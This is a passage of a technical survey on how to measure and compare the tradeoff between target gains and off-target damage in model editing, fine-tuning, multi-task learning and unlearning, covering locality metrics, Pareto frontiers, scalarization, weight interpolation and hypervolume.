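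A second test, which avoids some of this circularity, ranked ten editing methods by each measure on both datasets and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation (τ) was 0.97 for top-1 overlap, 0.75 for KL and 0.28 for exact match. It was −0.09 between the two-candidate score on MCF and token accuracy on ZsRE. A method's rank on the fixed-answer scores therefore depended largely on the dataset. The new measures still need to be read alongside efficacy, because WISE had the best top-1 overlap on MCF (97.7%) but only 18% of its edits succeeded.

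Papers still use different measures. *KLOD* (2026) reports KL divergence over the full vocabulary on unrelated prompts after 3,000 edits, while *FisherEdit* (2026) still scores each neighbour prompt by comparing two candidates.

### Edits that break the whole model

An edit can also damage a model far beyond the neighbouring facts. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang, Sun and colleagues showed that a single ROME edit could leave a model unable to write coherent text, and that locality scores could miss this damage. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Locality was a perfect 1, but perplexity rose from 68 to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, fell from 71% to 55%, close to guessing. Another edit changed the location of Vanderbilt University's headquarters to Toronto. Its locality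 score was 0, but perplexity and PIQA accuracy barely changed.

Yang and colleagues attribute the missed collapses to the small number of locality questions and to the narrow task, which only tests completing a fact. Averaging over many edits also hides the few that cause a collapse. For the GPT models, those few edits mostly involved a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduced the effect with an edit that placed China in Antarctica, which raised perplexity 50-fold. Yang and colleagues proposed measuring perplexity on ordinary text as a check that takes little compute, and treated values above 1,000 as a collapse.

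Later work shows that locality scores still miss collapse and that perplexity is not a sufficient check either. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in sequence with five pairings of model and method. In three of them, accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell to the level of guessing, while edit success stayed at 100% and neighbourhood locality looked normal. Anand also gave the models retrieved documents that contradicted each other and measured how often they answered correctly. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where AlphaEdit is a method that confines edits to directions meant to leave stored knowledge alone:

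| Model | MMLU | Perplexity | Accuracy with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75% | 9.8 | 59.2% |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 11.5 | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 30.7 | 2.9% |

The LoRA and AlphaEdit models end with nearly the same perplexity, far below the threshold of 1,000, but the LoRA model keeps its MMLU score while the AlphaEdit model scores no better than chance. When documents conflict, the MEMIT model loses 14 points even though its perplexity hardly rises, and the LoRA model loses 12 points even though its MMLU score is unchanged. This test was deliberately severe, since every question came with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, so losses in ordinary use may be smaller.

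### Change and correctness

Measures of change count improvements as damage. If we swap the two columns of the Montesquieu example, the original model answers "German" and the tuned model answers "French". The KL divergence is then 0.93 nats, almost as large as before, and top-1 overlap is still zero, even though fine-tuning corrected the answer.

Such improvements do occur. When Mitchell and colleagues edited large question-answering models, accuracy on other questions fell by less than 0.1 percentage points. They suggest that the models had not finished learning the task, so each edit gave them a little extra training. Some related facts should also change after an edit. If an athlete joins a new team, facts that depend on the team should change, but the athlete's nationality should not. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*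 (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores these two groups separately. Across five methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but so did 64.7% of the facts that the model had right and should have kept. A single KL value over both groups would combine the wanted changes with the damage.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, makes this distinction between capability metrics, such as accuracy, and distance metrics, such as KL. One of its distance metrics is the total number of flipped answers, which counts changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong equally. Harmon and colleagues count the two kinds of change separately.

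*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) finds that flips in compressed models grow roughly with the square root of KL, so the number of flips depends on how the divergence is spread over the tokens. Suppose two models both average 0.01 nats over 100 tokens. In the first, every token has 0.01 nats, so the average square root is 0.1. In the second, one token has the whole 1 nat, so the average square root is 0.01, which suggests about a tenth as many flips. Among pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, the one with the lower KL had more flips in 0.2% of cases when both comparisons used the same original model and text, and in 8.1% of cases across different texts for one model. KL is therefore safest for comparing recipes that start from the same model, on the same prompts.

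A measure of change shows how differently the tuned model responds to a set of prompts, while a benchmark shows how many questions it gets right. Measuring change matters most when people have already tested and approved the original model, because any large change weakens the evidence from those tests. If the original model has faults that the tuned model might fix, benchmark scores matter more. Measures of change need no answer key, so they can cover far more prompts, but the result still depends on which prompts those are. For example, after editing GPT-J with ROME, putting the edited statement before the same neighbour prompts raised the measured divergence fivefold. A team can also use both methods by running a large set of prompts through both models and grading the responses that changed most.

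## Producing the points on the curve

To draw a curve, an experimenter needs models that range from barely changed to heavily changed. Experimenters usually produce these by sweeping over one setting.

### Settings that move a model

| Setting | Change that usually raises target gain | What a clean sweep holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Task weights or data mix | More weight on target examples | Learning rate, number of steps |
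| Penalty on change | Weaker penalty | Data, learning rate, number of steps |
| Learning rate | Higher rate | Data, number of steps, shape of the schedule |
| Training time | More steps | Data, peak learning rate |
| LoRA rank | Higher rank | Data, number of steps, scale of the added part |
| Interpolation | More of the tuned weights | The original model and one tuned model |

Some of these settings change more than one thing. For example, many recipes use replay, which mixes in examples that resemble the original training data. If the number of steps stays fixed, a larger share of replay leaves fewer target examples to train on. Adding replay to a fixed set of target examples avoids this, but each run then takes more compute.

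A penalty on change can apply to the model's weights, as in EWC, or to its outputs, usually through KL divergence.

Sweeping LoRA rank can change the scale of the update as well as its capacity. Standard implementations multiply the added product BA by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant, so doubling the rank at a fixed α halves the multiplier.

Interpolation needs no further training. It mixes the original weights θ₀ with the tuned weights θ₁:

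θ(a) = (1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁

For a LoRA model, interpolating between the base and fine-tuned weights gives W₀ + aBA. Each new value of a requires only an evaluation, so the method is convenient for bringing two models to equal retention before comparing them. But a model's output does not depend linearly on its weights, so a = 0.5 may not give half the gain or half the loss.

### One penalty at four strengths

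Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied both a penalty and the amount of replay. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on five writing tasks such as simplifying text and composing headlines. Each run used LoRA on 1,000 target examples and minimised

SFT loss + β × KL(tuned ‖ original)

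where β is the penalty strength and the KL divergence covers the target task's own prompts. Gain is the rise in BERTScore, which rates how similar an output is to a reference answer. Forgetting is the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks. These results are averages over the four model sizes, and the replay columns add one passage of web text for every target example.

| β | Gain | Forgetting | Gain with replay | Forgetting with replay |
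|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Without replay, β = 0.01 nearly eliminates forgetting. Lowering β to 0.001 increases the task gain by half but causes seven times as much forgetting, so neither setting dominates the other. The run with no penalty is not on the frontier, because β = 0.001 gains slightly more and forgets much less.

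Replay further improves the tradeoff between gain and forgetting. At β = 0.001, it cuts forgetting from 8.4 to 2.8 points and reduces the gain by only 0.1 points. Replaying three passages per target example lowers forgetting to 2.0 points with a gain of 2.7, which dominates the same penalty without replay. But Riemer and colleagues estimate that this run takes four times the compute, so the comparison does not hold compute fixed.

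Every run used the same LoRA rank (32), learning rate (0.0001) and batch size (8), chosen after preliminary tests on the 3-billion-parameter model. The sweep therefore shows the penalty's effect only at that learning rate, not whether a lower learning rate with no penalty would have reduced forgetting with as little loss in task performance. The shared settings also make it harder to interpret the finding that larger models forgot more. Without a penalty or replay, the 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and ended up below the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its learning rate was chosen using a smaller model and may not have suited it.

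### What a weighted sum guarantees

Training with a KL penalty minimises a weighted sum of two objectives, so it is a form of scalarization. For K tasks, Xin and colleagues write the general problem as

θ̂(w) = argmin_θ Σᵢ wᵢLᵢ(θ), with every wᵢ > 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i, wᵢ is its task weight, and θ is the model's parameters. The task weights can also be set through the data mix. If a fraction wᵢ of the training examples comes from task i, the expected loss is the same weighted sum.

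Every solution of this problem is Pareto optimal, meaning that no setting of the parameters dominates it. If some θ′ dominated θ̂(w), its loss would be no higher on any task and lower on at least one. Because the task weights are positive, θ′ would then have a smaller weighted sum of losses than θ̂(w), which is impossible because θ̂(w) minimizes that sum. The weights must be positive because a task with zero weight could get worse without changing the sum.

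The guarantee applies only if training finds the exact minimum, and only to the losses in the sum. Riemer and colleagues' penalty measures drift on the target prompts, while their forgetting axis shows benchmark scores. A model could therefore be optimal for the two training losses and still lie behind the frontier on the measured axes.

The converse, that every Pareto optimal solution minimises some weighted sum, holds if all the losses are convex. This means that the parameters halfway between any two settings have a loss no higher than the average of the two settings' losses. Averaging the parameters of any two models on the frontier therefore gives a model that does at least as well as their average on both tasks, so the frontier has no dents. A straight line can then touch the frontier at any point with no models on its lower-loss side, and the slope of that line gives the task weights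 (one of which may be zero). Neural networks do not have convex losses, so some points on their frontiers may not minimise any weighted sum.

### A frontier point that no weighting selects

Suppose recipe A produces a sixth checkpoint, P6, with a gain of 23 and a loss of 4.5. P1 and P2 gain less, P4 and P5 lose more, and P3 is worse on both, so no other checkpoint dominates P6. We can then score each checkpoint as gain − λ × loss, where λ is how many points of gain one point of loss is worth.

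| λ | P2 (20, 2) | P6 (23, 4.5) | P4 (27, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18.5 | 21 |
| 1.75 | 16.5 | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 9.5 | 9 |

P6 beats P2 only when λ is below 1.2, and it beats P4 only when λ is above 2.67. No value of λ meets both conditions, so no weighting selects P6. On the plot, the straight line from P2 to P4 passes through a loss of 3.7 at a gain of 23, and P6 has a higher loss at the same gain.

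Other scoring rules can select such points. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on improving the software around AI agents, uses weighted Tchebycheff scalarization, which scores each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. For recipe A, the ideal point can combine the best value on each axis, a gain of 28 and a loss of 0.5. With equal weights, P6 falls short by 5 on gain and 4 on loss, so its score is 5. P4 falls short by 1 and 5.5, and P2 by 8 and 1.5, so their scores are 5.5 and 8. P6 is selected because it has the lowest score. The method doesn't guarantee full coverage in practice. In a reinforcement-learning test in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), linear weights missed the dented parts of a known frontier, and Chebyshev (an alternative spelling) weights found several more solutions but still not all of them.

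Lin, Zhen and colleagues (2019), in *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, constructed a case in which nearly the whole frontier is out of reach. A solution x is a list of d numbers, and the two losses are

f₁(x) = 1 − exp(−Σᵢ(xᵢ − 1/√d)²)

f₂(x) = 1 − exp(−Σᵢ(xᵢ + 1/√d)²)

Each loss is zero at one point, and the two points are 2 units apart. At each point, the other loss is 1 − e⁻⁴, or about 0.98. Halfway between them, both losses are 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.63. That midpoint is Pareto optimal, and its weighted sum is 0.63 for any task weights. But the better end point always has a weighted sum of 0.49 or less, so minimising the sum never leads to the midpoint. In 100 runs with different task weights, Lin and colleagues obtained only solutions at the extremes. Their own method divides the plane of losses into regions and searches for a solution in each. Ten runs of it gave solutions spread along the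 frontier. They designed these functions to have a concave frontier, so the example proves that the problem can occur but doesn't show that it is common.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) derived conditions under which a weighted sum of task losses cannot reach part of the frontier. They studied a linear network in which all tasks share one hidden layer and each has its own output. If the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, there is no tradeoff, because every task can reach its best loss at once. With fewer units, improving one task can make another worse. Hu and colleagues show that with a single unit, or with one unit fewer than the number of tasks, the achievable results form several curved surfaces. The frontier can have a valley where these surfaces meet, and a weighted sum cannot reach the balanced solutions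 at the bottom.

With a single unit, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if and only if the signs of some tasks' best possible predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks are negatively correlated. Two tasks always meet this condition, because flipping one sign is enough. As the number of tasks grows, the chance that randomly drawn tasks meet it falls very quickly. Hu and colleagues tested three tasks that violate it, predicting the torque of three joints of a robot arm. They fitted 100,000 models with random task weights, and the results clustered near solutions that favoured one or two joints. Two specialised optimizers found balanced solutions that none of these models had reached.

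As a remedy, they also propose choosing at random between two trained models for each input. In recipe A, using P2 for four sevenths of requests and P4 for the rest gives an average gain of 23 and an average loss of 3.7, which is better than P6. This fills in every dent, but it requires running two models, and the same question may get a different answer each time.

### Plain weighting against specialised optimizers

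Researchers have proposed many optimizers that aim to reduce the conflict between tasks. Most of them use each task's gradient, which gives the direction in which that task's loss changes fastest. Xin and colleagues compared five of them with plain weighting:

- MGDA looks for a step that lowers every task's loss.
- PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another task's.
- IMTL chooses a step at the same angle to every task's gradient.
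- GradNorm adjusts the task weights during training.
- RLW draws new task weights at random at every step.

In the main experiments, Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into both French (41 million training examples) and one other language, either Chinese (26 million), German (4.5 million) or Romanian (0.6 million). They used small models, with 120 million parameters, so that the tasks would compete strongly. For plain weighting, they varied the share of French from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points and tried six learning rates at each share, which made 54 models per frontier. They ran the specialised optimizers with the same batch size and number of steps, and tuned their learning rates too.

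For both Chinese and German, all five optimizers produced points on the frontier that plain weighting had already traced. In most runs, the task weights barely changed during training, so the optimizers were in effect doing plain weighting with fixed weights. They were also slower, because computing a separate gradient for each task cut training from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained with plain weighting, ran at about the same speed as MGDA on the small model, and making the model deeper improved the entire frontier.

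With Romanian, the losses on the training data still formed a clear frontier, but a curve drawn from them would have been misleading because there was no tradeoff on the test data. Plain weighting with about 30% Romanian and 70% French was best for both languages. At a batch size of 1,024, a full run with that mix goes through the Romanian examples about 200 times and the French ones about 7 times. More Romanian would lower the training loss further, but mainly by overfitting, which means learning details of the examples that do not carry over to new text. The specialised optimizers settled on nearly equal task weights and did much worse on the test data.

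The optimizers reach different points on the same curve, so their ranking depends on how the evaluation weights the tasks. MGDA ranked above GradNorm and PCGrad when French had 90% of the weight and Chinese had 10%, but below both when the weights were equal. A benchmark that averages the tasks equally therefore favors whichever optimizer lands near that balance. For every set of evaluation weights, plain weighting with a well-chosen mix did at least as well as any of these optimizers.

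Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion but explained it differently. They gave every task the same weight and added standard measures against overfitting (regularization), such as stopping early or penalising large model weights. This matched the specialised optimizers on image tasks and simulated robot control. They argue that the specialised optimizers also act as regularization. MGDA, for example, can stop wherever two tasks' gradients point in opposite directions, because no step improves both, while plain weighting continues until the weighted gradients cancel. To test this, they removed all other regularization from 40 classification tasks on photographs of faces. The specialised optimizers overfitted later than plain weighting, but plain weighting reached comparable accuracy if training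 stopped early.

The Romanian experiment counts against this as a general explanation. Extra regularization should help most on a small dataset, yet the specialised optimizers did worse there. Kurin and colleagues themselves present regularization as only a partial explanation. The two papers also disagree about equal weights. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Xin and colleagues found that most models on the frontier gave labelling less than 20% of the weight, while Kurin and colleagues found equal weights competitive. Part of the disagreement may arise because Kurin and colleagues allowed a different checkpoint for each metric, so their scores on this dataset may not all come from one model and cannot show a tradeoff within one.

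### Evidence from language models

Xin and colleagues left open whether their result extends to reinforcement learning or to the kind of training that produces a language model. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, got past the frontier of fixed task weights by training a translation model on French alone for 400,000 steps and then on a mix of French and Romanian for 50,000. The resulting frontier included much better Romanian scores than any fixed mix had achieved. Because the second phase was short, it could use a large share of Romanian without much overfitting. Training on one language first made no difference for French and Chinese, which both have plenty of data. In a model with 13 billion parameters, the method also improved results for languages with little data, though the comparison there was with a standard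 sampling rule instead of a full frontier.

Fine-tuning follows the same order, with a large dataset and then usually a small one, so it may do better than the best fixed mix. The second phase still needs some of the old data. When Choi and colleagues used only Romanian in that phase, the model forgot French and ended up worse at Romanian than with the mix.

Later work suggests that gradient-based optimizers have less to correct in large models. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with up to 1 billion parameters on several languages or types of text and found that the tasks' gradients seldom conflicted. PCGrad, which changes gradients only when they conflict, performed about the same as plain mixing. A method that kept adjusting the mix during training did better, improving average accuracy by 7.1% for a model trained on English and Hindi. This does not contradict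 the theorem about weighted sums, which assumes that training reaches the minimum. The changing mix may just produce a good model sooner.

In reinforcement learning, *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports a clearer gain for a specialised optimizer. Resolving gradient conflicts separately within parts of the network raised the average score over simple mixing by 4.3 points for a Qwen model and 4.5 for a Llama model. Resolving them across the whole network at once sometimes did worse than simple mixing. However, the baselines did not include a sweep of task weights like Xin and colleagues', so a better-chosen mix might have matched the optimizer's scores.

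It is also unclear how much of the frontier a weighted sum can reach when a language model learns from two rewards. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) show that varying the task weights reaches the whole frontier in an idealised problem with a KL penalty. The problem is not convex in the model's choices but becomes convex when restated in terms of how often each action occurs in each situation. The result assumes the model can adopt any pattern of behaviour, which a real network cannot. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the frontier irregularly in a language-model alignment task and attributes this to non-convexity, although imperfect training could produce the same pattern.

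Even where a weighted sum can reach the whole frontier, evenly spaced task weights can leave large gaps. For the original five checkpoints of recipe A, weights on the gain of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, with the rest on the loss, select P1 once, P2 twice, P4 five times and P5 once. Jiang and colleagues' method measures the distance between neighbouring results along the frontier and chooses the next weights so that the points are evenly spaced. In Riemer and colleagues' sweep without replay, forgetting jumps from 1.2 to 8.4 points between β = 0.01 and β = 0.001, so another run would be most informative there.

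Each extra point requires another training run. *AutoScale* (2025) says the main open problem for plain weighting is finding good task weights without much compute, and it proposes a way to find them within a single run. This can produce one well-placed model, but a curve still requires several.

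## Comparing two curves fairly

Suppose a team is choosing between recipe A and recipe B, an invented alternative with three models on its frontier. The table leaves out the hypothetical checkpoint P6.

| Recipe | Frontier models (target gain, off-target loss) |
|---|---|
| A | P1 (8, 0.5), P2 (20, 2), P4 (27, 6), P5 (28, 14) |
| B | Q1 (14, 1), Q2 (22, 5), Q3 (30, 9) |

A team could compare two tradeoff curves by checking whether one recipe dominates the other everywhere, comparing off-target loss at equal target gain, comparing target gain at equal retention, or reducing each curve to a single number.

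### Curves that cross

One recipe fully dominates another if, for every model on the other's frontier, it has a model that dominates it. The choice is then easy, whatever gain the team needs. Neither recipe does this here. Q3 dominates P5, but no model from B dominates P1, P2 or P4, and no model from A dominates any of B's three. The better recipe therefore depends on the gain required:

| Gain required | Lowest loss with A | Lowest loss with B | Better recipe |
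|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 (P1) | 1 (Q1) | A |
| 14 | 2 (P2) | 1 (Q1) | B |
| 20 | 2 (P2) | 5 (Q2) | A |
| 22 | 6 (P4) | 5 (Q2) | B |
| 27 | 6 (P4) | 9 (Q3) | A |
| 30 | none | 9 (Q3) | B |

Some of these reversals come from gaps between the models. At a required gain of 22, recipe A has to use P4, which gains 5 points more than necessary. If we join the models with straight lines, A is ahead for gains between about 15 and about 27, and B is ahead outside that range. The lines are only a guess, so if the recipes are close at some gain, that is a reason to train another model there.

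### Equal performance on the target task

Marek and colleagues compared forgetting at equal target performance. They trained small language models on English web text, fine-tuned them on Spanish until each reached the same Spanish loss, and then measured how much English the models had forgotten. They repeated this with KL penalties of different strengths. If a run had not reached the target within 100 epochs, they stopped it and plotted it as a failure.

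In one comparison, models of different sizes all started with the same English loss, and the larger ones forgot less. In another, models with 6 million parameters had trained on different amounts of text, and those with more training forgot more. Marek and colleagues attribute both results to spare capacity. A small model that has trained for a very long time has little room to learn Spanish without losing some English.

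With a weak penalty, every model reached the Spanish target but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced forgetting, but the small models and the heavily trained ones failed to reach the target. A plot of only the successful runs would make the strong penalty look better than it is.

Models that reach the same loss can also differ in how much training they needed. At lower learning rates, the models forgot less for the same Spanish loss, but the number of training steps rose in inverse proportion to the learning rate.

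The same rise in loss can also mean different things for models that start from different losses. In a related experiment with mathematical text, Marek and colleagues therefore expressed forgetting as an equivalent reduction in pretraining data. A value of 90% means that the fine-tuned model predicts the original kind of text as well as a model pretrained on 90% as many tokens.

Two models rarely match exactly, so a matched comparison needs a tolerance. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) compared two ways of protecting a model's other abilities while training it to forget certain data. It set a tolerance in advance of 0.25 percentage points between the two resulting models' accuracy on that data. The difference was 0.02 points.

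The right tolerance depends on how steep the curve is. Between P4 and P5, recipe A loses 8 points for each point of gain, so a mismatch of 0.25 points in gain could hide a difference of 2 points in loss. Matching on loss is safer there, because the same mismatch in loss corresponds to only about 0.03 points of gain.

### Equal retention by mixing weights

Unlearning is training that makes a model lose particular knowledge, such as private or dangerous information. Removing that knowledge is the target task, and damage to anything else is the off-target loss. Some methods remove more and others retain more, which makes them hard to rank. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, proposed a procedure called "unlearning with control" that first makes retention equal:

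1. Measure retention in the original model. Wang and colleagues use extraction strength, which is the share of a known answer that the model can complete word for word. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer before it reproduces the rest, the score is 0.75.
2. Mix the weights from before and after unlearning by interpolation, where a is the share of the unlearned weights.
3. Find the largest a at which the mixed model keeps a set share of the original retention, by binary search. If a = 0.5 retains enough, try 0.75; if not, try 0.25, and so on.
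4. Compare the extraction strength of the mixed models on the unwanted answers. Lower is better.

Wang and colleagues applied this to gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted answers. NPO also makes those answers less probable, but its updates shrink once the answers are much less probable than in the original model. Their version of NPO also had a KL penalty to protect other knowledge, while plain gradient ascent had no such penalty.

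The models had learned facts about invented authors and then had to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Before mixing, gradient ascent scored close to zero on both the unwanted answers and everything else, so the models were useless. NPO preserved more of the other knowledge but removed less of what was unwanted. Mixing makes NPO the better method overall in the example Wang and colleagues use to introduce the procedure.

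Their full results are less clear. These are the removal scores for Llama-2-7B after mixing, where the middle method is gradient ascent with its own KL penalty:

| Share to unlearn | Before unlearning | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with KL penalty | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

NPO beat plain gradient ascent in eight of twelve comparisons, which covered two models, three amounts of data, and both original and reworded answers. Gradient ascent with the KL penalty beat NPO in eight of twelve, but by less than 0.001 in two of them. Much of NPO's advantage over plain gradient ascent may therefore come from the penalty.

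Retention was also only roughly equal. When the smaller model, Phi-1.5, unlearned 10% of the data, the aim was to keep 95% of the original retention score. The gradient-ascent model kept 86% and the NPO model 92%. Gradient ascent removed more in that case, but perhaps only because it retained less.

Later papers adopted the procedure with different thresholds. *GRU* (2025) compared methods at 85%, 90% and 95% retention, which can reveal whether their curves cross. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), which shares some authors with the original paper, used mixing to choose hyperparameters. It allowed a drop of 10% for Phi-1.5 and 5% for Llama-2-7B and described these as the original defaults, but Wang and colleagues had used the reverse. Changing the threshold moves the comparison to a different part of each curve. These papers show that the procedure is practical, but using it doesn't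 test whether it ranks methods correctly.

### Whether a mixed model represents the method

Mixing assumes that behaviour changes smoothly along the straight line between the two sets of weights. If retention fell and then recovered along the way, the binary search could settle on the wrong mix. Wang and colleagues checked four methods on two models and found that retention and removal mostly moved steadily in one direction. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examines whether smooth paths exist between two unlearned models. Those paths can curve, so finding a smooth one would not show that the straight line from the original model is smooth.

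Even on a smooth line, a mixed model can differ greatly from what the method produces at gentler settings. Suppose we compare recipes A and B at a loss of 7 by mixing P5 from A and Q3 from B each with the original model, and suppose gain and loss shrink in proportion. Half of P5 gives a gain of 14, and seven ninths of Q3 gives a gain of about 23, so B looks far better. But recipe A also produced P4, with a gain of 27 and a loss of 6, while B's best model with a loss of at most 7 is Q2, with a gain of 22. Mixing reverses the ranking because P5 is a poor starting point.

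Results from Wang and colleagues show the same dependence on the starting run. In their experiment on unlearning 5% of the data from Llama-2-7B, stopping gradient ascent with the KL penalty earlier improved the removal score after mixing from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised the retention score from 0.72 to 0.79. Mixing had therefore not made up for training the first model too long.

Wang and colleagues prefer mixing to retuning each method because small changes in hyperparameters can change behaviour abruptly, and because many retuned runs never reach the desired retention. Mixing also takes much less compute. If a team would deploy the mixed model, mixing is part of the team's recipe and the comparison is fair, provided each method starts from a well-tuned run. Otherwise, the result may show how well a method's weights mix rather than how well the method works.

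The alternative is to train at several strengths and compare models that retain the same amount. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned knowledge returns after brief further training. Their method, FRP, sets to zero the weights that matter more for the unwanted data than for the rest. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, four methods had almost the same utility after unlearning, between 0.486 and 0.498. After further training, the average extraction strength for unwanted answers was 0.157 with FRP, 0.203 with an earlier pruning method, 0.248 with NPO and 0.320 with gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on other data to gradient ascent. In the main results for the 3-billion-parameter model, FRP again had a lower extraction strength than NPO (0.151 against 0.188), but the two can't be compared in the same way because FRP's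 utility after unlearning was only 0.555, against 0.663 for NPO.

### The best result within a limit

Researchers can set a limit on the damage, instead of making retention equal, and compare the best result each method achieves within it. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits perplexity to 1.15 times its original value. Its method rescales 4% of a model's weights to make the model less willing to follow harmful instructions, such as orders to lie or give sexist answers. The paper compares this method with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and with an earlier rule for choosing which weights to edit.

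For sexist instructions, the new method had the highest frontier of the three within the limit on all five models. On Llama-3.1-8B, its best setting gave 82.5% non-sexist answers, compared with 12.5% for steering and 7.5% for the earlier rule. On separate test questions, the chosen settings gave 67%, 24% and 17% respectively, so the lead was smaller but still large.

The result for lying depended on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-32B, the new method reached 97.9% honest answers on one benchmark within the perplexity limit, while steering reached 81.8%. On another benchmark, AI Liar, their frontiers crossed, so which method is better depends on the perplexity limit. The researchers also tried more settings for some methods than for others.

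A perplexity limit also doesn't prevent other kinds of damage. For sexist instructions, the chosen edits stayed within the limit but lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 0.5 to 5.4 points. They also made Llama and Qwen worse at following harmless instructions about style.

Adding more limits helps with this, but some methods may then have no qualifying model. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small models the birth cities of invented people and then made them unlearn some of these facts. A model qualified if it met three conditions:

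- It answered at most 15% of the unwanted questions correctly.
- It kept at least 80% of its accuracy on the other people.
- Its perplexity on ordinary sentences was at most 1.2 times the earlier value.

Gradient difference never produced a qualifying model. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, it lowered accuracy on the unwanted questions to 8% but raised perplexity to 1.4 times its earlier value. RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations, qualified on the same model only after Kaleem extended training from 600 steps to 1,500. A failure to qualify may therefore reflect too little training or tuning rather than a weakness of the method.

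Models within the limits can still differ in ways the limits don't cover. Kaleem froze the lower layers of some models during unlearning, which guaranteed that those layers still held the facts. These models answered the unwanted questions about as rarely as a model that had never learned the facts, but they relearned the facts much faster.

The choice of retention test matters just as much. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Two unlearning methods, gradient difference and PDU, scored 44.9% and 46.4% on a narrow retention test of questions from the training data, so they seemed well matched. On broader questions about general knowledge, they scored 64% and 87%. Both methods also removed facts closely related to the disaster. Accuracy on questions about the shuttle's other history fell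 from 44% before unlearning to 0% with gradient difference and 12% with PDU.

### One number for a whole frontier

Hypervolume is a common way to summarise a frontier in one number. With two axes, it is the area containing every combination of gain and loss that at least one model on the frontier matches or beats, bounded by a chosen reference point that represents a poor result. A larger area is better.

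For recipes A and B, take a gain of 0 and a loss of 15 as the reference point. We can divide the area into vertical strips. Each strip is as wide as the range of loss it covers and as high as the best gain available within that loss. Recipe A offers a gain of 8 from a loss of 0.5 to 2, a gain of 20 from 2 to 6, a gain of 27 from 6 to 14, and a gain of 28 from 14 to 15:

A = 1.5 × 8 + 4 × 20 + 8 × 27 + 1 × 28 = 336

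B = 4 × 14 + 4 × 22 + 6 × 30 = 324

Recipe A wins at this reference point, but recipe B wins if the reference point moves to a loss of 25. The move adds a strip to each area that is 10 points wide and as high as the recipe's largest gain. Recipe A's area grows by 10 × 28 = 280 to 616, and recipe B's grows by 10 × 30 = 300 to 624. The two recipes tie when the reference loss is 21.

No model from either recipe has a loss above 14, so the ranking flips because of a region that contains no models. The further away the reference loss is, the more the result depends on which recipe has the highest gain. The reference gain matters too. If only gains above 20 count and the reference loss is 15, B wins 68 to 64.

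Such flips can happen only when neither recipe fully dominates the other. If A dominated B, A's area would contain all of B's, so B's hypervolume could not be larger for any reference point. But a larger hypervolume does not prove dominance, as the example shows.

The team should base the reference point on the decision at hand and choose it before seeing the results. In *Automatic Discovery of Privacy–Utility Pareto Fronts*, Avent, González and colleagues (2020) studied training methods that limit how much a model reveals about any one person's data. They measured privacy loss by a number ε and set the reference point at ε = 10, the highest value they considered practical, and an error rate of 100%, the worst possible.

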